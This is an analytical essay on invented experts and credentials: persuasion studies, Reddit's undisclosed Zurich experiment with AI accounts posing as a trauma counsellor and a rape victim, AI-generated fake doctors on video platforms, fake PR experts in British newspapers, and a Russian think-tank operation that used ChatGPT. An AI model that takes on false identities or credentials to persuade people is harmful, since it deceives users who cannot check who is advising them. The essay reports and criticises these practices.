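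People use track records well only if they find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with AI advisers, some consistently right and others consistently wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable advisers 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong advisers persuaded participants 48% of the time and the reliable ones 38%. Patients often get no feedback either. Someone who takes beetroot for her blood pressure can check on a home monitor whether it has fallen, but she can't find out whether the beetroot prevented a stroke.

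### The same article from a different source

The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment on source credibility in 1951. They gave students identical articles on topics such as the sale of antihistamines without a prescription and the prospects for atomic submarines, and varied only the named source. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the topics, a net 23% or so of students moved towards the article's position when they thought the source credible, compared with about 7% when they did not. Students learned the facts equally well whether or not they thought the source credible.

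Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, apparently because students no longer connected the argument with its source. If this holds for invented doctors, the boost from a title may be short-lived, but a customer could still buy a subscription before it fades.

Hovland and Weiss compared famous names and publications, about which students already had opinions, so their experiment doesn't show how much a credential alone can persuade. Nobody has an opinion of Dr Farncombe, so any credibility she has must come from her title.

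### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known recent attempt to measure AI persuasion outside the lab took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers, who asked not to be named, replied to posts through AI accounts without disclosing this. One account posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and others posed as a rape victim and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

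Their preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three ways of producing the replies. In the generic version, the models received only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from old posts. The third version used a model trained further on comments that had won deltas. Each version produced 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge cut these to one through a knockout tournament.

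| Source of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The gap between the AI replies and the human ones is large, but the human figure includes everyone who replied directly to a post, even people who wrote hastily. The researchers also compared the AI with individual regulars, and the generic version did better than about 98% of them. They replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. Guessing the poster's age and politics seems to have added very little.

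None of this shows what the trauma counsellor's credential contributed, because the researchers didn't post otherwise identical comments with and without it, assigned at random. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) have since coded 1,532 of the AI comments, which Reddit allowed the moderators to release. About 43% adopted some identity and 65% appealed to personal experience, but only 59 comments, or 3.9%, cited formal training or professional expertise. If these comments resemble the sample the researchers analysed, those 59 could account for only about a quarter of the successes, even if all of them had won a delta. Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research.

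In March 2025 the researchers told the forum's moderators what they had done, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The moderators' post, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, quotes the team's defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that a researcher had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The moderators replied that people had not come to the forum to be experimented on. They said OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who had not consented. They also complained that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" its ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without going back to the commission.

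According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the commission had from the start called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, described the experiment as one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The university formally warned the principal investigator. It first told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*). Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering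 legal action.

The team's defence is weakest on the false credentials. To learn whether AI comments persuade people on a real forum, the researchers arguably had to hide that AI wrote them, but they did not have to claim that one commenter was a trauma counsellor. They learned nothing from that claim because they never tested its effect. Someone who had been abused could have taken that account's comments as a professional opinion. Experiments on deception can also be run with consent. Jones and colleagues warned participants beforehand that the study involved some deception and promised to explain it afterwards.

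### Labels, facts and arguments

Laboratory experiments have come closer to isolating the effect of a credential. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, then had an AI model argue against it. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the AI or expert label made no detectable difference. Only 21% of the expert group said anything to suggest they suspected an AI.

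Calling a source an "expert" may still make it more persuasive. Many people regard AI as an authority in its own right, so the experiment may have compared two credible sources. It had no group that thought it was arguing with an ordinary stranger. Boissin and colleagues also cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive when labeled as the work of a human expert.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find that the label mattered for COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and which one made no difference. So participants seem to have responded to a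 human rather than a qualification, perhaps because they saw the human as more neutral. However, none of these occupations requires much knowledge of viruses, and a supposed virologist might have reduced confidence further. A seller who uses AI to write as Dr Farncombe would at least benefit from seeming human.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that arguments matter more than credentials. The researchers had an AI argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. It worked about as well when the researchers announced that the AI would try to change people's minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief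 fell by only 3.8 points. Participants who had changed their minds mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes a similar pattern in politics, where chatbots were more persuasive when they gave specific evidence or examples.

An invented expert might therefore persuade people mainly through what the AI writes for her, with the white coat as decoration. I think the coat still matters more than this suggests.*

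Many of the "facts" in these conversations themselves rested on authority. For example, the AI said that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, steel in the World Trade Center had reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C. Few participants could have checked this, so it was esoteric in Goldman's terms, and they had to take it on trust. Costello and colleagues found that citing sources and experts was associated with larger changes in belief, by 3.2 points per standard deviation, compared with 4.9 for facts and rebuttals, though the difference was not statistically significant. The version without facts also cited fewer sources, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of evidence from that of cited authority. People may also be poor judges of what persuaded them.

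Trust in the source also made some difference. The AI changed more minds among people who trusted AI, although it still worked on those who didn't. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports another experiment, in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

Shoppers may also see far less argument than participants in the standard version, who read over 1,200 words tailored to their own beliefs. A product page may offer only a face, a title and two sentences about beetroot, which gives customers more reason to rely on the title. This is an inference, and an experiment could test it by showing people the same product page with and without the cardiologist.

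### Three harms

The most obvious harm is a false belief about the subject, such as that beetroot can replace blood pressure tablets. In separate experiments, Hovland and Weiss showed that a credible source can shift opinion, and Jones and colleagues showed that an AI can talk people into wrong answers. Neither experiment compared an AI-written falsehood under an invented doctor's name with the same falsehood unsigned, so the size of the combined effect remains a guess.

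Appeals to authority are common in misinformation. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found them in about 65% of 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. But sound medical advice also appeals to authority, and the count does not show how many people believed a claim because of the appeal.

Even if everything Dr Farncombe says is true, someone can also make a decision without the qualified advice she thinks she has had. A real cardiologist might have asked about the patient's kidneys or other tablets, and would have had to answer for a mistake. The most striking measurement of trust in a claimed title comes from a study published in 1966. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "Dr Smith" telephone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, which was really a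 harmless pill. Twenty-one set about giving it before an observer stopped them. In a later study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to comply.

Neither study compared the doctor with a caller who had no title, and nurses are used to taking doctors' orders. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence of how patients respond to invented doctors online. Those doctors can attract large audiences, but view counts don't measure how many viewers put off seeing a real doctor.

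The remaining harm, lower trust in real experts, has the weakest evidence. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption* proposes that convincing fakes will make people chronically sceptical of genuine medical advice, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. It cites survey data in which people who often saw health misinformation on social media were more likely to distrust health care institutions, with an odds ratio of 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.48). The paper describes this as "1.66 times more likely", which overstates the difference unless distrust is rare. If 20% of the people who seldom saw misinformation were distrustful, an odds ratio of 1.66 would imply about 29% among those who often saw it. The survey also covers misinformation in general, and people who already distrust doctors may look at more of it or may count what doctors tell them as misinformation.

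Guo and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that teaching American adults about common persuasion tactics, including appeals to authority, did not change their belief in true claims. But learning about these tactics is different from discovering that one's cardiologist was made up, and the experiment did not measure trust in doctors.

An invented expert is most likely to cause false beliefs and bad decisions while nobody has noticed that the expert is fake. Once people notice, distrust can spread, and some of it would be reasonable. If half the cardiologists in someone's feed were fake, she would be right to give the title less weight, but she would then also discount the real cardiologists telling her to keep taking her tablets.

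## Invented experts used to sell products and win publicity

A supplement seller who invents a cardiologist wants customers to trust the cardiologist. Many of the invented experts in British newspapers seem to have also been meant to move a shop's website up the search results.

### How a quotation becomes a link

Suppose a reporter is writing about sleeping badly in hot weather and needs an expert by four o'clock. She posts a request on a service such as ResponseSource or Qwoted, which passes it to people in public relations (PR). An agency working for a mattress shop replies within the hour with three paragraphs from a "sleep consultant". The reporter uses two sentences and names the shop where the consultant works, and she may link to its site.

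The agency wanted the link more than the quotation. Search engines treat a link from an established site as a sign that a page is worth showing, so links from national newspapers help the shop appear near the top when people search for mattresses. Marketers call this search engine optimisation, or SEO. It works even if no reader remembers the consultant, which may be why so many of these experts promote businesses that have little to do with their subjects.

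A PR agency without a sleep consultant can invent one and use a chatbot to write her comments. Laura Purkess, consumer features editor of The Sun, told Waugh about a PR contact with no surname or agency name. The contact often sent three or more ready-written comments, on virtually any subject, less than an hour after a request.

The reporter is the first person to rely on the credential, and sometimes she can easily check it. George Driscoll, a PR manager who was himself looking for comments on food trends, got a good reply from a pastry chef with a recipe blog. He saved her number and looked at the WhatsApp profile photo, which showed a man. A reverse image search identified the man as an SEO worker for the blog, and the chef did not exist.

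### Barbara Santini

Barbara Santini was probably among the most prominent psychologists in Britain by number of mentions. For years, the Telegraph, Vogue, the Daily Mail and many others published her views on subjects that came to include astral projection and how often to change a pillow. Journalists said they had reached her through ResponseSource. Her main online presence was on the website of Peaches and Screams, a sex toy shop.

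In April 2025 Waugh tried to find the person behind the quotations. Santini claimed an Oxford degree but did not appear on the professional registers of psychologists. Waugh could find no LinkedIn or social media profile for her, and her address was a serviced office. She said by email that she could not take calls. When Press Gazette's editor, Dominic Ponsford, asked on WhatsApp for her credentials, "Barbara S" replied that they were a matter of record and threatened to sue.

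Press Gazette published all this but did not claim that she was invented. That caution was reasonable. British law does not protect the plain title "psychologist", so people can use it without joining a register, and plenty of real people avoid phone calls and social media, though few of them seek so much publicity. Waugh also did not establish whether AI wrote any of her comments. Qwoted had disabled her account soon after it was created because it had doubts about her credentials and the user's login location.

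Nine months later, Waugh (2026) wrote flatly in *Named* that Santini does not exist. Waugh gave no new proof there and called her a psychiatrist, which is a different profession with a different register. The evidence shows only that nobody could confirm that she existed or had any training. That is enough for an editor to stop quoting her, because experts are responsible for showing that they are qualified, but telling the public that she does not exist requires stronger evidence.

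The evidence is better when an expert claims a job that requires registration. Every practising GP in Britain has to be on the medical register, but in 2023 Byline Times could not find Charlotte Cremers there. She was a supposed London GP who offered comments in exchange for links to the same sex toy shop. Her quotations were still on the websites of The Sun and the Daily Express when Waugh wrote about her in 2025.

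A name missing from a register can be a pen name, so its absence doesn't prove that the person is fake. "Dr. Kim Bado", for example, is the pen name of Hakim Bahdo, a physician who, according to Indicator, heads the obstetrics and gynaecology department of a hospital in Saarland, Germany.

The best proof that a persona is invented is an admission from whoever runs it, but that can be ambiguous too. The essay-writing company Academized told Waugh that the name and photo of Rebecca Leigh, the "science educator" who would not pose with her hand in front of her face, were not real. It also said that the profile described one of its writers, who had been guaranteed anonymity. If so, a real person was behind the comments, but the journalists who quoted her still could not know whether that person was the biochemist described in the profile.

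### A list and a sample

The January article introduced a list of more than 50 apparently fake experts whom British titles had featured more than 1,000 times. Press Gazette left out real people with inflated expertise and tried to contact every brand involved. More than 20 of the experts came from three related companies, MyJobQuote, PriceYourJob and HomeHow. Press Gazette had already published a dossier of over 500 stories that drew on MyJobQuote's press releases. If the 1,000 includes those stories, this one group accounts for about half the total. Waugh could find no way to hire the group's gardeners and interior designers, who offered advice to people across the country.

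AI supplied many of the portraits and much of the writing. Press Gazette checked both with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI made an image or text. Pangram rated one picture 99% likely to be artificial. It showed a nutritionist called Kirsty Thomas at a table behind a banana about three feet long. Thomas had applied to join Pressflow, a service that puts experts in touch with journalists. In one surge of applications, Pressflow turned away 25 of 37 applicants because it doubted they were authentic. A high score does not prove that an expert is invented, since a real nutritionist could use AI for her picture and press releases.

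In February 2026, Waugh and Ponsford tried to find out how common invented experts are (*Faces of fakery*, 2026). A partner company, NeoMam Studios, searched The Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star for phrases such as "expert warns" and took the 50 most recent matches from each. The researchers compared the experts in these 250 articles with company websites and LinkedIn profiles. They counted 24 who did not exist, were untraceable or had no name.

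That is nearly one in ten, but not all 24 were necessarily invented. They include Jessie Chambers, a travel writer whose employer admitted that she was not real, and an anonymous "pilot" with tips on when to book flights. Pangram rated the pilot's article as entirely AI-generated, but that does not establish whether a real pilot was involved. The share may also be higher than in the press generally, because Press Gazette picked five titles that had published fake experts before, and articles that announce an expert's warning probably rely on press releases more than most. However, the count may be too low because it would have missed an invented expert with a convincing LinkedIn profile.

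Global Work and Travel, the company Chambers supposedly worked for, defended her as "an editorial byline and representative voice" for its staff's knowledge. Detection software rated her portrait and most of her blog posts as AI-generated. Readers cannot check her invented trips the way they could check Bourbaki's proofs. The company has since reworded her biography.

Press Gazette withdrew its suspicion that Jessica Leoni, a relationships expert for a dating site aimed at married people, was invented. It had questioned her identity because porn actresses were using the same photograph that appeared of her in The Scottish Sun. The site replied that it had not supplied the photograph and that Leoni had 14 years' experience in the business. An odd photograph is weak evidence that an expert is invented when the newspaper may have added it.

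The Sun deleted five of the seven articles that Press Gazette flagged to it. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, said it was searching its archive for others and now keeps a directory of PR agencies it trusts. News UK, Reach and Yahoo News have also removed stories after a Press Gazette investigation, according to its article *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*. Deletion works fairly well against this kind of deception because it removes the link the client paid for along with the quotation.

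### Reviewers and reporters

Some companies invent the writer as well as the person quoted. In November 2023, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated's website had published product reviews credited to Drew Ortiz, who had supposedly spent much of his life outdoors. Futurism found his portrait for sale on a site that sells AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said the reviews came from an outside company, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that humans wrote them under pen names. People involved told Futurism that AI had also produced some of the text. The publisher took the reviews down and ended the partnership.

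AdVon's explanation, even if true, would not excuse inventing Ortiz, because his biography gave readers a reason to trust his choice of equipment. Websites commonly earn a commission when a reader buys something through a review, so somebody stood to profit from that trust.

Esme Gelder, presented as a perfume expert, is a more recent example. Waugh and Ponsford came across her in an article in The Sun, then found her name on lifestyle sites full of links that earn the publisher a share of any sale. The detection programs rated the articles they tested as fully AI-generated and her picture as probably AI-generated. The Sun deleted its article after Press Gazette flagged it. The evidence that Gelder is invented is circumstantial, since nobody has admitted to creating her.

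Invented freelance journalists can be used to sell articles. In August 2025 Press Gazette reported that at least six publications had removed work by "Margaux Blanchard", including Wired, which had run her article about couples who marry inside the game Minecraft. Jacob Furedi, an editor, had become suspicious when she pitched a story about a secretive Colorado town that he could not find on any map. Wired began to doubt her when she could not give its accounts department the usual details and asked to be paid by PayPal or cheque. Running the article through two AI detectors did not help, because both judged that a human had probably written it.

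*Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a Press Gazette investigation of four finance writers suspected of being fake: Nikolai Kuznetsov, Reuben Jackson, Luis Aureliano and Joe Liebkind. Together they have more than 1,000 articles in outlets such as Forbes and HuffPost. Their portraits were either stock photographs or probably AI-generated, and Press Gazette found no sign of them online apart from their financial writing. They often recommended cryptocurrencies from clients of a PR firm, MarketAcross. Kuznetsov's defunct website shared an address with a second firm that has the same founders as MarketAcross. A managing partner of both firms said that the firms employ no journalists and that their staff do not operate the profiles.

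None of the four answered Press Gazette, and none of the outlets could show that they were real. The pattern is strong, but it doesn't prove who ran the profiles or whether real people wrote under the names. AI can have played only a modest part, because one of the projects the four promoted dates from 2017, when no chatbot could have written a publishable column about it. People must have written at least some of the articles.

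Academic publishing has also had invented reviewers, and creating them took even less technology. In 2012 Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean plant scientist, admitted steering his papers to reviewers whose email addresses led back to him or his associates. An editor had noticed that the reviews arrived within a day. A chatbot could have helped him write the reviews faster, but the scheme depended on journals that let authors suggest their own reviewers and did not check the addresses.

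### Doctors made for video

An expert quoted in a newspaper needs only a name and a few good sentences, but a doctor on video also has to move, talk and look convincing. Such doctors now vary enough that Athni (2026), in *Classifying Physician Deepfakes*, set out to sort them for a medical journal. The most useful question about any of them is probably whether a real doctor is involved and, if so, whether that doctor agreed to it. Claire Whitmore, the cardiac surgeon on YouTube, does not exist. David Taylor-Robinson is a real doctor who never agreed to appear in the videos of him. Other doctors take part willingly, such as Bahdo, who uses a pen name, and the Mayo Clinic surgeon, whose replica is disclosed.

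Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, has done the most to count invented doctors. Its reports cover YouTube (*YouTube’s fake doctors*, 2026), Instagram (*AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram*, 2026) and Facebook (*From Doctors to Healers*, with data from August 2026).

| Platform | Accounts | Followers or subscribers | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,046 | 23.7 million | 1.84 billion |
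| Instagram | 25 | 3.6 million | 397 million |
| Facebook | 232 | 81.5 million | Not counted |

These totals count people more than once if they follow several accounts. The researchers also searched specifically for fake-doctor accounts, on Facebook partly by looking through the followers of accounts they had already found, so the figures do not measure what share of health videos come from fake doctors. They show rapid growth on YouTube, however, where 77% of the channels had opened since January 2025.

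Most of the 81.5 million followers in the Facebook figure belong to accounts that don't feature doctors. Of the 232 accounts, 37 are profiles of supposed doctors and 47 are health pages that use AI-generated doctors in their posts. Together, these have about 11 million followers, which is still a large audience. The other 148 accounts, which feature grandparents, Amish characters and healers, have 70.7 million. Natalia Martín, a psychologist whom Maldita.es consulted, said that people who distrust conventional medicine may find these characters more credible. Sellers might therefore reach such people more easily with these characters than with invented doctors.

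South Korean figures give a better idea of what viewers come across. A state health agency there examined the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos about older people's health from April 2026. *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* (김, 2026) reports that 42 used AI, 24 of these posed as doctors or other experts, and only six of the 100 featured a real expert. Because the agency chose the videos by topic and popularity, its sample is less open to the objection that it found fakes because it was looking for them.

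AI makes nearly everything in these videos. On Facebook, Maldita.es identified AI-generated content by visible watermarks and flaws such as unreadable lettering. Google's Gemini also detected a hidden watermark in a clip in which "Dr Alejandro Gómez" promises that four fruits starve cancer cells. Within about six months, the Instagram account of "Dr. Marlon Campbell" went from showing a lemon in a white coat to a doctor with Asian features, and then to an African American doctor. Maldita.es found that 44% of the Instagram accounts had changed their name at least once.

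Claire Whitmore's medical evidence is mostly made up too. codysumter went through 101 of her videos and found 235 references to named studies, of which only 28 (12%) led to a real publication. In her most popular video, she claims that higher blood pressure is good for older people and cites four studies, but three do not exist and the fourth is a large trial that found nearly the opposite. She also describes 281 patients, 36 of them called Margaret. These inventions may not be hallucinations, because codysumter found that makers of such channels share explicit instructions for including fictional studies and patients. There is no proof that Whitmore's operators used those instructions, though her scripts fit them closely.

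The comments under her videos are some of the few direct signs of what viewers do with the advice. One commenter, a 72-year-old man with diabetes, thanked her in his first comment and within about three months reported that he had halved his blood pressure medicine and stopped his statins, which his real doctor was not happy about. Nobody has confirmed the story, and people already unhappy with their tablets may seek out such videos. But several other commenters wrote that they had given up or refused statins. People can even trust the credential over family. A man named Coffman told Indicator that a relative had preferred Dr. Valentine's advice about hydrogen peroxide to his because "this is a doctor and you're not".

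### How the videos earn money

One source of income is the advertising revenue that YouTube shares with qualifying channels. codysumter puts the rate for medical videos as high as $10 to $20 per thousand views. At that rate, the seven million views Whitmore's channel drew in its first six months would have earned $70,000 to $140,000, or less if some views earned nothing. The channel's operators also sell an $89 e-book, in which they tell readers with signs of heart failure to turn at once to Chapter 6, which does not exist.

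Maldita.es found that 64% of the Instagram accounts also sell products with supposed health benefits, mainly supplements. Science Feedback found that most of the TikTok accounts it examined sold nothing openly, but several had enough followers to qualify for payments from TikTok. A rule against fake doctors in advertisements would miss those accounts, because they use fake doctors to attract views rather than to sell products.

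Platforms can therefore stop paying channels without judging each medical claim. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule that stops channels from earning advertising money if they mass-upload videos of AI characters discussing sensitive topics. Ten days later, Maldita.es' *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours* (2026) examined 20 channels whose thumbnails promised to cure cancer within a day and found that 45% still earned money from YouTube. The new rule may not have taken full effect by then. But YouTube already banned claims of a guaranteed cancer cure, and when Maldita.es reported one video from each channel, all 20 were still online 72 hours later.

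Platforms have acted faster when governments or legislators asked them to. After a South Korean lawmaker raised the agency's findings, Google reviewed the 100 videos and the 51 channels behind them, closed ten channels and deleted 31 videos. It added missing AI labels to 13 more and stopped payments on ten, as 김 reports. In Brazil, the attorney general's office asked Google to remove 97 YouTube profiles of AI-generated doctors (ISTOÉ's *AGU notifica Google por perfis de IA com desinformação na saúde* (2026)). Meta told Maldita.es that it had taken measures against some of the 25 Instagram accounts. Three of them, with over 800,000 followers in total, had carried the blue badge that is supposed to show that Meta has verified the account holder's identity.

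### Kilo's seventy doctors

The people behind these accounts are usually unknown, and some may be working alone. The largest documented case, however, involves products linked to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company with audited financial statements and revenue of €404.3 million in 2025. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, reports that seven newsrooms investigated advertisements for these diet apps, supplements and health devices and found more than 70 invented doctors and health experts.

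One advertisement on Meta's platforms was headlined "Cardiologist Warns" but cited a gynaecologist, Dr. Miranda Harris. It linked to an article on a site called Health Insider, credited to Alexandra Pierce, MD, which quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist. All of these experts recommended the same diet app, but none of them existed, so their agreement gave customers no evidence about the app. About eight in ten of the advertisements in the sample led to sites that looked like health news.

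The operators did not bother to keep their doctors consistent. More than 3,000 advertisements quoted an endocrinologist called Elizabeth Hartman, and Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* counted at least 40 different photographs of her. Someone scrolling past one advertisement has no reason to compare it with another. The people who ran the Badani network in 2020 had to be more careful because an editor might look up a columnist.

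AI made some of Hartman's faces, while others were stock photographs or of unknown origin. The network also used the names and likenesses of real physicians without permission. It might therefore have managed without image generators, though they made new faces easy to produce. Invented doctors cost almost nothing with or without AI, and most of the money went on advertising them. Kilo spent €221.5 million on marketing in 2025, and Meta showed the sampled advertisements 443 million times in the European Union. The doctors' contribution to revenue is unknown, because the company also sold its products in other ways and the sample covers a small part of its advertising.

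The journalists traced the network through company records, Meta's public archive of advertisements, the apps themselves and former employees. Before publication, Kilo responded to their questions by announcing that it would withdraw five products, audit the marketing of all its subsidiaries and set rules for synthetic content, according to Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026). Maldita.es had reported 100 of the advertisements to Meta, which acted on 22. Lithuania's consumer protection authority has since said the case may show signs of fraud (15min's *Vartotojų apsaugos tarnyba apie „Kilo“: gali būti ir sukčiavimo požymių*).

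### When the doctor is real

Full Fact investigated the altered videos of Taylor-Robinson. These should have been much easier for a platform to deal with, because he could disown them. Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, could do the same for the eight videos of him from the same account. Baydili and colleagues cite the term "embodied authority transfer" for this use of a real clinician's face or voice, which can damage the clinician's reputation as well as mislead patients.

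TikTok took more than six weeks to ban the account. It first told the University of Liverpool that the videos broke no rules. After Taylor-Robinson and his children complained, it decided that they did, but it only limited how widely they could spread. It banned the account after Full Fact emailed on 24 September. By then, the most popular clip had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error for the delay. Google added labels to similar videos on YouTube, but Full Fact could see no action by Meta on the accounts it had reported.

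Full Fact did not establish who made the videos, which sent viewers to Wellness Nest, a supplement company that pays people for bringing it customers. Some of the links seemed to contain codes used to work out whom to pay. Wellness Nest said it had no connection to the accounts. Full Fact found a blog explaining how to earn money from the company with deepfakes, so outsiders may have made the videos for the commission. A seller that pays for referrals can profit from a false endorsement without making it, and perhaps without knowing about it, whether the doctor is real or invented.

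TikTok eventually removed the videos under its rules on impersonation and misinformation. Meta forbids accounts that misrepresent an identity to deceive people, which covers invented people too, but someone still has to notice that the doctor is not real and report it. An invented doctor has no colleagues who might spot the fake, as one of Taylor-Robinson's did.

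## Invented experts in influence operations

Political operators who invent an expert usually want to hide where an opinion comes from, whereas a company that invents a cardiologist to sell a diet app wants money from the people who believe in her. A column praising Russia's role in Africa looks more independent if readers think its author is an academic with a Norwegian doctorate than if they know that someone in Russia wrote it and a manager marked up the draft.

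An *influence operation* is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Much of what outsiders know about AI in these operations comes from *takedown reports*, in which companies describe accounts they removed for abuse and what those accounts did. OpenAI can see what operators ask ChatGPT to write, and Meta can see what they post on Facebook and Instagram.

### The International Burke Institute

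Probably the most elaborate case either company has described involves a whole research institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute calls itself an "expert community" and gives an address in Tel Aviv. Its website was registered in February 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found no archived copy with any content before that October.

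The institute lists hundreds of experts. In July 2026 the list included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky, neither of whom has commented publicly. It also included Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, two scholars who died before the institute existed. Several of the living experts say they have nothing to do with the institute. Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, learned he was listed when a Czech newsroom contacted him, according to Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt reports finding on the list at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denies.

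The institute's main product is the Burke Sovereignty Index, which supposedly measures the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries in seven areas, from economics to "cognitive sovereignty". The United States ranks first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. Putting America at the top may have been shrewd, because a reader looking for Russian propaganda would not expect it. The institute's country reports were much less subtle. One argued that Donald Trump arrived in Beijing as leader of the world's most sovereign country and then voluntarily gave some of that sovereignty away. Another compared France under Emmanuel Macron to a safe that someone had opened to sell the contents.

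OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the experts listed on the website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, wrote one of them for Cambridge University Press, on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, but the institute credited it to a professor at Nottingham. The institute credited an article on migration to Kate Howell of the Migration Policy Institute. Howell is a food scientist in Melbourne, and the page used her photograph.

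OpenAI thinks the operators wanted genuine content on the site while obscuring where it came from. That may be right in general, but the Howell case looks more like a mix-up. One of the migration article's three real authors is Kate Hooper, and after OpenAI published its findings, someone changed the name on the page to hers.

Most of these experts were therefore real people. The operators had invented an institute and listed them as its experts without their consent, which is impersonation. Howell was a real scientist whose post at the Migration Policy Institute was fabricated. Copied work also has an advantage over text written by a chatbot, because a sceptical reader who opens an article will find competent research.

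After OpenAI shared what it knew, Meta traced a network of invented experts on Instagram who posed as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) calls them "full-stack synthetic personas" because the operators had used AI to make their profile photographs, videos of the same nonexistent people talking to the camera, and supporting material such as biographies and research articles. The operators also uploaded fabricated papers by fictitious authors to genuine academic hosting sites, where someone checking on the institute might find them.

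The institute denies being part of any foreign operation. According to The Jerusalem Post, it says it keeps a library of scholarship "with full source attribution". That claim is hard to reconcile with what happened to Samad's article. The institute has also argued that other people's use of its index does not prove they are cooperating with it. That is true, but it does not explain why people in Russia were asking ChatGPT to promote the institute while hiding that they were Russian.

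It is less clear who ultimately ran it. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. Šlerka also discusses leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm. One leaked plan, translated on Khodorkovsky's blog as *Projects 2026*, begins with a think tank whose English website was already running while work on "concealment" continued. The Burke Institute would fit that description, but so would other fake think tanks. Meta attributes several other networks to the agency but links this one only to unnamed actors in Russia.

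### What ChatGPT contributed

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the institute's articles. Some appeared on accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others on accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary users. ChatGPT also wrote replies to strangers on the newsletter platform Substack, usually ending with a request to follow the institute. One operator had ChatGPT write German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another used it to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise their activity in Russian.

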